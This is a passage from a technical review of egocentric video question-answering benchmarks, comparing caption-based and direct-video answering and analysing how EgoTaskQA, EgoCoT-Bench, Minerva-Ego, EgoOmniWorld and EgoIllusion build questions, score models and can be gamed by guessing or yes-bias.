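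Twelve models were tested in two conditions. In the video condition, a model received evenly spaced frames up to its limit, which was 768 for most. In the caption condition, it first captioned each 30- or 60-second window of the video, sampled at one frame per second, without access to the questions. It then answered from its timestamped captions alone. The table shows five of the models, with scores in percent.

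| Model | Text only | 30-second captions | 60-second captions | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.5 | 55.7 | 53.2 | 58.8 (786 questions) |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.6 | 52.0 | 51.4 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30.9 | 49.3 | 46.9 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26.1 | 47.7 | 44.9 | 42.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 28.4 | 42.1 | 39.8 | 42.8 |

On videos over 20 minutes, 10 of the 12 models scored higher with captions than with video when using 30-second windows, and 8 did when using 60-second windows. On shorter videos, most models did better with video. Gemini 3 Flash got the highest score in the table, also with video. It was scored on only 786 of the questions in that setting, so its video and caption scores are not strictly comparable, but long video was clearly not a weakness of every model.

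The comparison favored captions in one respect, because the captioning model processed all 3,600 frames of an hour-long video, while the video condition left out almost four-fifths of them. Liang's team therefore repeated the test with six Qwen models, using the same frames for both conditions. The table shows the average lead of captions over video in percentage points, with 95% intervals that account for correlation between questions about the same video. The averages for shorter videos are derived from the other two rows.

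| Videos | 30-second captions | 60-second captions |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20 minutes | +3.22 (0.45 to 6.07) | +2.55 (−0.11 to 5.23) |
| 20 minutes or less | −2.1 (−6.35 to 2.24) | −5.3 (−9.17 to −1.29) |
| All | +2.12 (−0.27 to 4.60) | +0.92 (−1.38 to 3.18) |

Extra frames explain only part of the advantage. On the whole benchmark, 30-second captions put these six models 2.9 points ahead when the captions covered every second, and 2.1 points ahead with matched frames. But the remaining lead is small, and only the interval for 30-second captions on long videos lies entirely above zero. The control also doesn't show how much extra frames contributed to GPT-5.2's lead, which was the largest at almost 15 points. They may explain a much larger share of it.

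### Do models use long video badly, or do the questions suit captions?

The matched-frame result suggests that models use long video badly. Given the same frames, the same model did better when it captioned a few at a time and then read its captions than when it received up to 768 frames at once. This happened only with long videos, where there is more to keep track of. Several models also did worse when the evidence was in the middle of a video, though captions largely removed this problem for GPT-5.2.

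But the questions may also cover exactly what captions record, namely objects, actions and places. Liang's team tagged 96% of its questions as involving details of objects and 84% as involving details of actions, and a typical template asks where an object was when the wearer did something. The question writers did not work from captions, but they and the captioning models probably both favor things that are easy to put into words. Video would have a better chance on a benchmark full of questions about details people rarely mention, such as the smoke in the onion clip.

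The type of question can't easily explain why captions win on long videos and lose on short ones, unless the questions about long videos are of a different kind. It may explain why captions lose by so little on short videos. Most plausibly, the models handle hundreds of frames poorly, and using captions does little enough harm on these questions for that weakness to show.

The result also applies only to models that process the video in a single pass, whereas the caption condition gives a model dozens of separate passes over the recording. Liang and colleagues did not test systems that are given the question first and then watch the video piece by piece, or that search the frames directly. Such systems might outperform both the captions and the single pass.

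Two further experiments address what captions lose. In the first, the team swapped captions between models. Qwen3.5-27B scored 42.8% with 30-second captions written by the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B, while the small model scored only 38.8% with captions written by the large one. A large part of the difficulty therefore lies in using the text.

In the second, a system searched the captions for relevant moments and then looked at a few frames from them. It changed the caption-based answer only if the frames strongly supported another option. This raised Qwen3.5-2B's score by up to 5.3 points, but Qwen3.5-27B's best score rose only from 49.3% to 49.4%. Either missing visual details rarely caused the large model's errors, or the few extra frames did not show those details.

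Reusing captions also takes far fewer tokens. With 32 questions per video, the Qwen models needed 14,000 to 20,000 tokens per question, including those used to write the captions, compared with about 743,000 for direct video. For a wearable assistant that answers questions all day, this saving may matter more than a gain of three points.

### Finding the moment and understanding it

The newest results on EgoLifeQA come from *EgoCITE*, a retrieval system by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026). They identify two common reasons why searching captions fails. The first is that captions often make little sense on their own. If someone asks whether all the packages are outside and Jake replies "Yes", an entry with only the reply is useless. EgoCITE has a language model rewrite each entry using the previous five minutes as context, so that this one records Jake confirming that all the packages are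 outside.

The second reason is that ordinary search compares meanings and ignores time. More than three-quarters of EgoLifeQA's questions contain words such as "last", "usually" or "yesterday". EgoCITE therefore ranks entries by

score = S × R,

where S measures how similar an entry is to the query in meaning and R how well its time fits. R is 1 within the time range that a language model infers from the question, and 0.99ʰ for an entry h hours outside it. An entry that is a day off keeps 0.99²⁴, or 79%, of its score. This is a gentle preference, which leaves room for vague expressions such as "at breakfast". In a question about the last appearance of milk, it moved the right entry from 26th place to 8th. The system can search up to five times, and then chooses about 15 entries from which to answer.

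With GPT-5.4, EgoCITE scored 63.8% on EgoLifeQA, about 14 points above the best earlier memory system that Zhang and colleagues tested. They also gave models a whole week's captions as a single text of 700,000 to 900,000 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 60% this way and GPT-5.4 about 55%. GPT-5.4 did better with a few well-chosen entries than with the full text, and each question cost 11 cents instead of almost four dollars.

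EgoCITE and the two models with the long text received no video, only human-written captions and speech transcripts. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the captions instead, a version of EgoCITE with a smaller model scored 60.3%, compared with 61.5% with the human captions. In the *EgoLife* tests a year earlier, the difference had been 9.5 points. Captioning has evidently improved, although the researchers gave Gemini handwritten notes on each person's hair and clothes because faces in the released footage are blurred.

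EgoLifeQA marks when the evidence for each answer occurred, so failures to find the evidence can be separated from failures to use it. EgoCITE with GPT-5.4 answered 36.2% of the questions incorrectly. In 24.9% of all questions, it answered incorrectly without having found the marked moment, and in 11.3%, it retrieved the marked evidence but still chose the wrong option. Some errors in the second group may be due to gaps in the captions, because an entry from the right time can lack the detail that the question needs.

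This division is only approximate, since the paper's figures aren't quite consistent. EgoCITE retrieved an entry from the marked time for 49.6% of the questions. Subtracting the 11.3% that it still got wrong leaves 38.3% answered correctly with that evidence. To reach 63.8% correct overall, it must have answered another 25.5% correctly without the marked evidence, but the paper reports 12.6%.

On either figure, a system can often answer without the marked moment. VideoRAG, an older system than and different from the Video-RAG in the SuperMemory-VQA tests, retrieved the marked time for only 2.0% of the questions. It still answered 43.4% of the time-related questions correctly, where chance is 25%. Some answers must be available at other moments, as with a habit that recurs every day, and a model may guess others from the options. A text-only test would show how many answers can be guessed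 that way.

The winners of the 2026 CASTLE challenge also blame missing evidence. The challenge has four-option questions about more than 600 hours of video from worn and fixed cameras. *CASTLE2026 Team WDL Technical Report* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry. Extra training raised its score from 21% to 50%, and using more frames per video then raised it to 58%. The second gain supports the team's view, but it was much smaller than the first. Because 21% is below chance, part of the gain from training probably came from teaching the model to answer in the required form.

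Giving a model only the few marked seconds, as Di and Xie did on QaEgo4D, isolates understanding more cleanly. The timestamps in EgoLifeQA and CapMem would allow the same test with current models. The difference between those scores and the models' usual scores would show how much they lose by having to search.

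## EgoTaskQA, EgoCoT-Bench and Minerva-Ego: causes, goals and reasons

Finding the right moment in a recording shows what happened, but a user may also want to know why it happened or whether it could have gone differently. HourVideo includes some handwritten causal questions. EgoTaskQA, from 2022, has thousands, which a program generated from annotations of what each action changed. EgoCoT-Bench, Minerva-Ego and EgoOmniWorld, all from 2026, also link answers to evidence in the video. Researchers scored models' reasons as well as their answers on EgoCoT-Bench and Minerva-Ego.

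### What a causal question can test

Questions about causes can test four different abilities. The simplest is identifying the order of events. In the invented onion clip, viewers can see C lift the pan and then turn the burner down. But order is weak evidence of cause. C also lit the burner before chopping the onion, and the chopping did not depend on the flame.

Explaining an action by its goal is harder, because a goal is not visible. In the onion clip, C very likely wanted to stop the onion from burning, but only C could confirm it. The answer key for such a question is usually an annotator's judgment.

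A question about an effect, such as what the onion will look like in two minutes, is easier to check. The benchmark's builders can cut the video before the outcome and compare a model's prediction with the remaining footage.

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened under different conditions, for instance whether C could have chopped the onion without lighting the burner. The video can't settle this because it shows only what did happen. To grade answers, the builders need annotations that list what each action requires and what it changes. Chopping requires an onion and a knife but no heat, so C could have chopped the onion with the burner off. The onion would have stayed raw, though, because frying requires heat. A multimodal model scores well by agreeing with these annotations, including any mistakes in them.

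### How EgoTaskQA generates its questions

*EgoTaskQA* (Jia, Lei and colleagues, 2022) uses first-person videos from LEMMA, a 2020 dataset of people doing household tasks in kitchens and living rooms, alone or in pairs. The team cut the videos into about 2,000 clips of around 25 seconds, each with five actions on average. LEMMA already included action labels. Paid online workers added the state of each changing object before and after each action. They described these states with 14 attributes, such as cleanliness, shape and whether a container is empty, and 48 relationships, such as one object being on top of another. For clips with two people, they also marked whether each person could see an object and knew what the other was doing.

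A program then filled in question templates and looked up the answers in these annotations. It produced 368,000 questions, and the team selected 40,000 of them so that no answer would be too common. Within each category, "yes" and "no" are equally frequent. The table shows the four question types, with reworded examples.

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 21,000 | Which object changed when the person opened something? |
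| Predictive | 4,000 | What will the person do after this video? |
| Explanatory | 9,000 | Which action made the cup clean? |
| Counterfactual | 6,000 | Without washing something, could the person still change the apple's shape? |

For predictive questions, the program looks up the next three actions, which are not in the clip.

The templates do not fully separate goals from effects. *Supplementary Material for EgoTaskQA* (Jia, Lei and colleagues, 2022) lists one template about what the person wants an object to be and another about how an action would change it. Both run the same program, which returns the object's state after the action. In a purposeful task, the goal and the effect are often the same, but a person who drops a plate did not want it broken. In the onion clip, this method would answer that C wanted the pan "off the burner", without mentioning the smoke.

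### One counterfactual question, step by step

Jia and colleagues illustrate their annotations with a person who gets a cup from a microwave and puts it in front of someone else. The table shows a simplified version of the annotations for the cup.

| Action | Position before | Position after |
|---|---|---|
| A1: get the cup | in the microwave | in the hand |
| A2: give it to the other person | in the hand | in front of the other person |

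Using one of the templates, the program can form the question "If the person did not get the cup from the microwave, could they give it to the other person?" To find the answer, it compares the two actions. A2 depends on A1 if they involve the same object and some attribute s of that object meets three conditions:

- A1 changed it: s₁(before) ≠ s₁(after).
- A2 started from the value that A1 left: s₁(after) = s₂(before).
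- A2 changed it again: s₂(before) ≠ s₂(after).

The cup's position meets all three. The program therefore removes A1 from the sequence, marks A2 as impossible and returns "no". It does the same for any action that depends on A2, directly or through other actions. If the person had also cut a watermelon, that action would remain possible because it shares no changing object with A1.

When A1 changes an attribute and A2 leaves it as it is, Jia and colleagues call the actions "related" and exclude them from questions about dependency, because the annotations can't show whether one was necessary for the other. This rules out some of the clearest cases of dependency. For example, opening the microwave changes its door from closed to open, and getting the cup leaves the door open. These actions would normally count only as related, even though the microwave has to be open before someone can take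 the cup out.

The rule can also produce a dependency where there is none. Suppose someone washes a cup and then pours juice into it, and the annotator records that the juice made it dirty again. Cleanliness then meets all three conditions, so the answer marked correct would be that the person could not have poured the juice without washing the cup, even though juice can be poured into a dirty cup.

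Workers checked the generated answers to 50 random questions per category and accepted 80% of the counterfactual answers and 74% of the explanatory ones. These figures, which the paper calls human performance, measure how often people agree with the answer key. With only 50 questions, the 95% interval for the 80% figure is about 69% to 91%. A model that scored well above these figures might have learned the key's mistakes.

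### What the video adds

Jia's team trained six video models on part of the benchmark and tested them on the rest. The table shows results in percent for HCRN, the best model overall, with and without video.

| Type | Most common answer | HCRN, text only | HCRN, video | Answers people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 18.6 | 33.6 | 43.5 | 88 |
| Predictive | 1.6 | 24.3 | 36.6 | 88 |
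| Explanatory | 8.0 | 30.6 | 40.6 | 74 |
| Counterfactual | 23.6 | 40.4 | 48.0 | 80 |
| All | 15.4 | 32.5 | 42.2 | 80 |

HCRN did best on counterfactual questions, but video helped least on these. With text alone, it reached 84% of its counterfactual score, compared with 66% of its score on predictive questions. Another model, VisualBERT, scored 42.0% on counterfactual questions with video, and its text-only counterpart scored 41.3%.

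One reason is that many of these questions are easy to guess. Always giving the most common answer is right 23.6% of the time. Since "yes" and "no" are balanced, this suggests that nearly half the counterfactual questions have a yes-or-no answer. The wording can also help models guess. The standard questions replace many object names with "something", and models scored higher when the team restored the names. For example, a model that reads "cut the watermelon" can infer that the watermelon ended up in pieces.

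Jia's team also built a harder split to make such associations less useful. Its test questions refer to actions indirectly, for instance as "the action before getting something". On counterfactual questions, HCRN's score fell to 34.8% with text only and to 43.6% with video. Video added 8.9 points, up from 7.6, so the harder split reduced guessing but made the video only slightly more important.

Later progress was uneven across question types. *DMC$^3$* (2025) lists a trained model that beats HCRN by 17 points on predictive questions (54.0%), but by only 4 points on counterfactual questions (52.1%) and 3 points on explanatory ones (43.7%).

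Newer scores are often not comparable with these. General multimodal models answer in free text and have not been trained on the benchmark's fixed list of answers, so *Exo2Ego* (2025) turned the questions into multiple choice, adding the four wrong answers closest in meaning to the right one. For a yes-or-no question, a model can presumably rule out three of the five options without the video, so chance is effectively 50%. Plizzari and colleagues kept the open-ended format when they audited first-person benchmarks, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 57.8% on EgoTaskQA without video.

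### EgoCoT-Bench: scoring the explanation

*EgoCoT-Bench* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) requires models to explain their answers and compares the explanations with reference rationales, because a correct answer does not show how a model reached it. The benchmark has 3,172 four-option questions on 351 videos from Ego4D, four other datasets and the team's own recordings.

The team first converted each video into a scene graph, a record of which objects are present, where they are, which hand touches them and how they change over time. After people corrected the graphs, the team traced a path through each one from the evidence to an answer, and a language model turned that path into a question, answer options and a step-by-step rationale. Each question keeps its timestamps and the boxes marking the relevant objects. Four annotators screened the results, others cross-checked them, and a lead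 reviewer settled disagreements.

A judge model, Qwen-Max, scored each explanation from 0 to 5 against the reference. The "spurious correct rate" is the share of correct answers whose explanation scored 2 or less:

SCR = (correct answers with a score of 2 or less) / (all correct answers).

The table gives results, in percent, for five of the 19 models tested. The fourth column is accuracy times 1 − SCR, the share of all questions that a model answered correctly with an acceptable explanation. The last column covers questions about which recent action caused an outcome.

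| Model | Accuracy | SCR | Correct and well explained | Cause of an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.3 | 7.3 | 66.1 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.9 | 4.3 | 65.0 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.7 | 4.9 | 63.4 | 70.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.1 | 5.6 | 60.5 | 67.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 60.8 | 24.7 | 45.8 | 61.9 |
| People | 95.9 | – | – | 95.0 |

Qwen3.5-27B had the highest accuracy of all 19 models. GPT-5.2 had the lowest SCR and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B the highest. The explanations are worth scoring because they can reveal differences that accuracy hides. InternVL3.5-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the last two models in the table, are only three points apart in accuracy but 15 points apart when weakly explained answers are excluded.

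For most of the stronger models, a correct answer rarely came with a poor explanation. That is encouraging, but the measure is lenient. An explanation for the right option will share much of its content with the reference rationale because both argue for the same option. A model can also choose an answer by habit and then write a plausible justification for it. The judge seems reliable. On 2,800 responses, it gave the same score as human raters 75.3% of the time and was within one point 96.7% of the time.

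Models did better on questions about prediction and causes than on questions about earlier events. The best score was 87.0% for an object's next state but only 67.7% for where an object had been earlier. An object's next state often follows from what people usually do with it, but its earlier location depends on what happened in the video. On tracking an object through its role in a task, the best model scored 45.3%, compared with 92.0% for people.

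The most direct causal questions in the benchmark are about the cause of an outcome. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, scored 74.7% on them, about 20 points below people. The main results include no text-only test, so it is unclear how many of these questions a model could answer without the video, by choosing the action that usually has that effect.

### Minerva-Ego: showing a model where and when to look

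*Minerva-Ego* (Nagrani, Uijlings and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark written entirely by people. It has 1,160 five-option questions on 156 videos from HD-EPIC, a collection of kitchen recordings. The videos last from 10 seconds to 75 minutes and average 20 minutes. Each question requires at least two skills, such as counting and following changes of state.

Each answer comes with a reasoning trace, a numbered account of how a person would work it out from the video. The average trace contains 122 words and 6.3 timestamps and refers to 2.8 objects. Most of these objects have masks, which mark the exact area an object covers in a frame.

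The team used the masks to test how a model performs when it gets help finding the evidence. In one condition, they circled the relevant objects in red and wrote their names on the frames. In another, they chose frames that contain these objects. The table shows scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Text only | 27.5% |
| One frame | 29.3% |
| 64 frames | 40.1% |
| 256 frames | 44.5% |
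| 256 frames, relevant objects circled and named | 47.3% |
| 256 frames chosen to show relevant objects | 47.4% |
| 256 frames with both kinds of help | 50.3% |
| 1,024 frames without help | 49.8% |
| People, full video | 91.8% |

With 64 frames, GPT-5 scored 37.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 30.5%. All these models date from 2025, so the gap between current models and people may be smaller.

The text-only score is low partly because the team used four language models, one of them from the Gemini family, to find questions that could be guessed from the text. They rewrote most of these and removed the rest. But scores also rise steadily from 64 to 512 frames, which is good evidence that the questions depend on brief events. In a video of average length, 64 frames are 19 seconds apart and 1,024 frames are just over one second apart.

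Both kinds of help together added 5.8 points, about as much as quadrupling the number of frames. Some of that gain may come from hints that give away the answer. In one example, the wearer rinses some eggs, and the question is what else their left hand touches first. The answer is the smaller egg carton, which the hints mark on the frames.

The team also tried a version without human annotations. Gemini named the objects that seemed useful for a question, and a separate program located them. Choosing frames this way and writing the objects' names on them raised the score to 47.0%. Circling the objects did not help, perhaps because the program sometimes circled the wrong thing.

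Nagrani and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly because they do not correctly perceive and locate the relevant objects. The hints alone only weakly support this, because a model with the right objects marked in the right frames still got half the questions wrong. The models' explanations are better evidence. A judge model rated explanations from four models for accurate perception, correct timing, sound logic and completeness, and all four did worst on perception and well on logic. The explanations also mentioned only 20% to 50% of the objects in the human traces. These ratings cover the explanations as a whole, so they do not show how often a right answer had a wrong reason.

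Asked why a green and white mat moved, GPT-5 gave a plausible but wrong answer: a vacuum cleaner had pulled it. Its explanation was that the vacuum was close to the mat at 0:50, the mat had shifted, and no frame showed anyone lifting or kicking it. The camera wearer had actually picked up the mat at about 0:48.

### EgoOmniWorld: from one event to the next

*EgoOmniWorld* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) looks for causes and goals across longer stretches of activity. It describes activity as a cycle in which the wearer notices something, forms a goal, acts, and then responds to how the action changed the world. The onion clip contains such a cycle, in which C's frying produces smoke, and C sees it and lifts the pan.

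The benchmark has 24,166 question groups based on Ego4D and HD-EPIC, and 3,882 of the groups are for testing. A group is either a single question or a conversation of two to four questions. The groups fall into four categories. The table gives an invented example of each from the onion clip, with scores in percent for the best model overall and the best open model.

| Category | Example | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3-Omni-Thinking |
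|---|---|---|---|
| Node: one state or action | Where is the knife? | 54.7 | 42.0 |
| Edge: a link between two | Why did C lift the pan? | 60.3 | 46.7 |
| Chain: several links | How did lighting the burner lead to C lifting the pan? | 66.4 | 53.2 |
| Loop: a response to an action's result | How did C change the cooking after seeing the smoke? | 69.3 | 55.5 |
| All | | 61.5 | 48.2 |

Language models built the benchmark from the footage and its narrations, and people reviewed a random sample of the questions. The models recorded a goal only if speech, context or later events supported it, which is stricter than treating an action's effect as its goal. They linked two episodes only if something carried over from one to the other, such as an instruction, a failure or an unfinished task; being adjacent or involving the same object was not enough. Even so, the paper warns that a connection in its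 records is "not proof of causality".

The 11 tested models mostly did better on chains and loops than on single facts. Following several causal links is unlikely to be easier than recognizing one state, so the questions about linked events probably contain more clues. They often come in conversations, where earlier questions reveal part of what happened, and a language model can fill in a familiar sequence. Chen and colleagues do not present the categories as levels of difficulty.

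The scores are also less precise than the size of the test set suggests. Gemini's percentages are consistent with a test on 1,112 groups, only 128 of them chains, which would make the standard error for chains about four points. Gemini scored higher on loops than on single facts by almost four standard errors, so that difference is probably real.

A text-only judge model, Qwen3.8-27B, compared each answer with the reference. It did not separately check the reasons for correct answers, so the results have no equivalent of EgoCoT-Bench's spurious correct rate.

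Training on the benchmark's other questions raised the score of the small model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 36.4% to as much as 48.3%. Part of this gain may come from the model learning the style of the answers. A version of the retrained model also improved on EgoTempo, which it had not trained on, from 20.4% to 24.8%. That is 22 more correct answers out of 500, which could be partly luck.

### Inferring a cause or recalling the usual one

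Recalling how tasks usually go is compatible with causal understanding. Someone who knows that frying needs heat can correctly say that C could not have fried the onion on a cold burner, and people answer most such questions this way. It is harder to show that a model can work out the cause in a particular video, even when that cause is unusual.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor test of that claim. A model that always names the usual cause will be right whenever the usual cause is the correct answer, without inferring anything from the video. This may happen often, because household footage consists largely of familiar activities. In EgoTaskQA, HCRN could get most of its counterfactual score without any video, which suggests that general associations are enough for much of that benchmark.

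Pairs of similar clips would be a better test. In one clip, C lifts the pan because the onion is smoking, and in the other, C lifts it to make room for a pot. Both clips have the same question and answer options. A model that always chooses the smoke answer would score 50% if each question were scored separately, but zero if it had to answer both questions in a pair correctly to get credit.

The results so far suggest that models know a good deal about what actions require and what they change, and that the stronger ones can usually give an acceptable reason for a correct answer. There is much less evidence that they can identify an unusual cause. Consistent with this, models tested on Minerva-Ego did comparatively well on counterfactual questions and changes of state, and badly on counting and on whether an event occurred. The benchmark has fewer than 50 questions about cause and effect,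 too few for the team to report a separate score.

In the mat example, GPT-5 blamed the vacuum, the usual cause, but the wearer had lifted the mat. GPT-5's logic was not the main problem, since a person who missed those two seconds might well have blamed the vacuum too. The frames it cited were at 0:50 and 0:55, so the lift may have fallen between two frames.

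## EgoIllusion: questions about things that did not happen

EgoIllusion tests whether models report plausible events that never took place, by asking about actions, objects and sounds that are not in the recording. GPT-5 made this kind of mistake on Minerva-Ego when it said a vacuum cleaner had moved a mat that the camera wearer had moved by hand. *EGOILLUSION* (Seth, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) presents 8,000 questions about more than 1,400 first-person videos. The best of the ten models tested scored 59.4%, compared with 86.1% for people.

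### Illusions and hallucinations

Despite its name, EgoIllusion tests for hallucinations, which are reports of things that are not there. A model that reports C adding salt in the onion clip has hallucinated, because that never happened. Mistaking the smoke in the clip for steam would be an illusion, which is a mistaken perception of something that is there.

Other researchers have tested models on true illusions, with quite different results. Ohira, Hirasawa and Komachi (2026), in *Can Video LLMs See Through Illusions?*, collected videos whose illusions develop over time, and report that some models resist them better than people do. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) describes a test with still images. The researchers told the models Sonnet and Haiku that the side opposite the illusion was slightly larger, then asked which side looked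 larger. Both models mostly named the side that the illusion makes look larger. On control images, however, Sonnet named the side given in the statement about 84% of the time. A model's answer can thus follow the picture in one case and the wording in another, so wrong answers on EgoIllusion are also hard to interpret.

Many researchers use "hallucination" more broadly. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes cases where the evidence is in the video but the model gets the order, duration or people wrong. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) also counts denying that a visible object is present. EgoIllusion's scoring is just as broad, because it treats every wrong answer as a hallucination. But a model that answers "no" about a real action has missed something, so Gemini 1.5 Pro's 59.4% accuracy doesn't mean that it invented something in the other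 40.6% of its answers.

### Listing what the wearer did not touch

About 46% of the videos come from a captioned part of Ego4D, 31% from the kitchen collection EPIC-KITCHENS, and the rest from two smaller datasets. Most last between 30 seconds and 5 minutes. The team kept videos with varied activity and dropped monotonous ones, such as those of someone stirring a pot for several minutes. They also favored scenes with partly hidden objects to make mistakes more likely, so the scores reflect performance on fairly difficult footage.

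To ask about an object that the wearer ignored, the question writers needed to know what was in view besides the things in the narrations. The team took the set of used objects, U, from the narrations and had GPT-4o list all visible objects, V, in selected frames. The untouched objects are then

V − U, the objects that are in V but not in U.

If GPT-4o detects a toaster in the onion clip and no narration mentions C using it, the toaster counts as untouched. The audio model Qwen2-Audio added sounds such as sizzling, and people corrected the results.

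The subtraction depends on consistent names and complete narrations. If a narrator writes "pan" and GPT-4o outputs "skillet", the skillet looks like a separate, untouched object. The answer marked correct for "Did C lift the skillet?" would then be "no". The manual check probably caught many such cases. An action the narrator left out is harder to catch without watching the whole video.

Five graduate students with experience in video annotation wrote the questions over four weeks. The questions cover six tasks and are yes-or-no in all but the last.

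| Task | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event order | 2,000 | Did the person wash the car after putting the hose down? |
| Objects used | 2,000 | Did the person peel the potato with a knife? |
| Hand actions | 1,000 | Did the person carry the timber? |
| State changes | 1,000 | Did the person put down the blender jar after taking it? |
| Sounds | 1,000 | Did you hear the sound of the cash register? |
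| Open-ended questions | 1,000 | Why did the person push the bicycle? |

The state-change questions are about whether the wearer completed an action, such as closing a fridge after opening it, while Ego4D's task of the same name is to find the moment when a change begins.

### Three ways to make a false question

The first method is to add a false premise to a question. For a video without a hat, "Where did the person leave their keys?" becomes "Why did the person leave their hat?" The right response is to say that this didn't happen, as with the question about which hand C used to add the salt. Seth and colleagues call this "prompt injection". In computer security, that term usually means hiding instructions in text for a model to follow, but these questions contain no instructions.

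In the second method, the writer replaces the object the wearer used with one that was present but unused. For the onion clip, "Did C pick up the knife?" could become "Did C pick up the toaster?" To answer correctly, the model has to both recognize the toaster and establish that C never picked it up.

The third method reverses the order of two real events. C chopped the onion and later turned the burner down, so the correct answer to "Did C chop the onion after turning the burner down?" is no. The guidelines recommend choosing events four or five steps apart, so that a model can't infer the order from a short stretch of video.

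According to the paper, half of the benchmark uses the second method and a quarter uses each of the others. But the writers' guidelines cover more than the second method. For questions about objects, writers are to choose a plausible replacement that is *not* on the list of objects in the events. For hand actions, they are to change the verb, for instance from picking up an object to throwing it. This half of the benchmark therefore seems to mix unused objects, absent objects and wrong actions, which may differ a good deal in difficulty.

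A model could also guess some answers from general knowledge. People rarely chop an onion after frying it, so the example about event order is easy to answer without the video. The paper reports no text-only test that would show how common such guessing is. Newer models may be especially good at it. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study in which four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six other visual benchmarks without seeing any images.

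### What people and models scored

The table shows scores in percent for people and five of the ten models. LLaVA-OneVision appears in two sizes, with 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. A dash means the model does not process sound.

| Task | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | MiniCPM | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | VideoLLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event order | 86.5 | 60.8 | 47.5 | 47.3 | 67.5 | 64.5 | 38.9 |
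| Objects used | 88.4 | 68.1 | 73.9 | 69.5 | 58.5 | 60.5 | 41.2 |
| Hand actions | 84.2 | 61.8 | 66.7 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 40.2 |
| State changes | 91.1 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 56.8 |
| Sounds | 86.3 | 52.5 | – | 50.1 | – | – | 52.6 |
| Open-ended questions | 80.1 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 57.3 | 51.2 | 51.2 | 56.1 |
| Reported average | 86.1 | 59.4 | 58.8 | 58.9 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 47.6 |

All the open models except VideoLLaMA2 averaged between 55.8% and 58.9%. Guessing would score 50% on the yes-or-no tasks if true and false questions are equally common. Gemini averaged 61.2% on these tasks and people averaged 87.3%, weighted by the number of questions. Correcting for guessing lowers these scores to about 22% and 75%.

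Seth and colleagues conclude that larger models do not hallucinate less. The two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision have the same average, but they are only one pair, and both are small. Google and OpenAI have not disclosed the sizes of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The results give no reason to expect an improvement from size alone, but they don't rule one out for much larger models.

The ten models' scores on open-ended questions are surprisingly close, ranging from 50.1% to 57.3%, even though guesses on such questions should rarely be right. By comparison, GPT-4o scored at most 44.4% on EgoTempo's open-ended questions. The scoring method may explain this. A judge model first decided whether each reply assumed the object was there, and the team then assessed whether the reply was factually correct. If the first step largely determined the result, these questions also work much like yes-or-no questions.

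### What a habit of saying "yes" does to accuracy

In all five tasks, Gemini's and MiniCPM's wrong answers to the yes-or-no questions were more often "yes" than "no". This suggests a yes-bias, a tendency to agree regardless of what the video shows.

Let t be the share of true questions that a model answers with "yes", and f the share of false questions that it answers with "yes". On a balanced set, half of the questions are true and half are false, so accuracy is

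a = ½t + ½(1 − f) = ½ + ½(t − f).

Suppose a model answers "yes" to 90% of the true questions and 70% of the false ones. Its accuracy is ½(0.9) + ½(0.3), or 60%, close to the scores in the table. Wrong "yes" answers make up 35% of all answers and wrong "no" answers 5%, so seven out of eight errors are a wrong "yes".

Another model answers "yes" to 60% of the true questions and 40% of the false ones. It also scores 60%, but it answers "yes" and "no" equally often. Accuracy on a balanced set depends only on the difference between the "yes" rates for true and false questions, so it can't distinguish the two models.

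Scoring questions in pairs, as with the two clips of C lifting the pan, can distinguish the two models. If a model's answers to a true question and its false counterpart are independent, it gets both right with probability t(1 − f), which is 27% for the first model and 36% for the second. VideoHallucer, a 2024 benchmark of mostly third-person video, gives credit only when both answers are right, as *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) explains. Huang and colleagues list Gemini 1.5's score on VideoHallucer as 37.8%. A model that answered each question correctly 61% of the time, independently, would score about the same.

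Seth and colleagues ran their own paired test on 200 clips and four models. They replaced the main object in the question with a random one, or added unrelated background sounds to the video, and required a correct answer to both versions. All four models scored below 50%. The drop was larger for sound, at 32% for Gemini and 28% for MiniCPM.

Much of this drop comes from the stricter rule. A model that is right 58% of the time on single questions would score 34% on pairs if its answers were independent. The team concludes that the models neglect sound and rely on language patterns. That would follow if the added sound changed the right answer, for example if the sound of a phone ringing was added and the question was whether a phone rang. If the right answer stayed the same, a model that ignored sound would have given the same answer twice, and its score would not have dropped. The paper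 doesn't make clear whether the right answer changed.

### How balanced the questions are

The calculation above assumes equal numbers of true and false questions, but the paper doesn't give the proportion. The writers' guidelines require an equal split for hand actions, with two true and two false questions per set, and for one of the two types of question about objects. They set no ratio for event order, state changes or sounds. They therefore require an equal split for at most 3,000 of the 7,000 yes-or-no questions.

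If s is the share of true questions, accuracy becomes

a = st + (1 − s)(1 − f).

A model that says "yes" to 90% of true questions and 70% of false ones would score 48% if 30% of the questions were true, and 72% if 70% were. Without knowing the share of true questions, it is hard to tell how far a score is above chance. If most questions were false, that could also explain some of the excess of wrong "yes" answers, since only false questions can produce them. Reporting the score for always answering "yes" would have given the share of true questions in each task.

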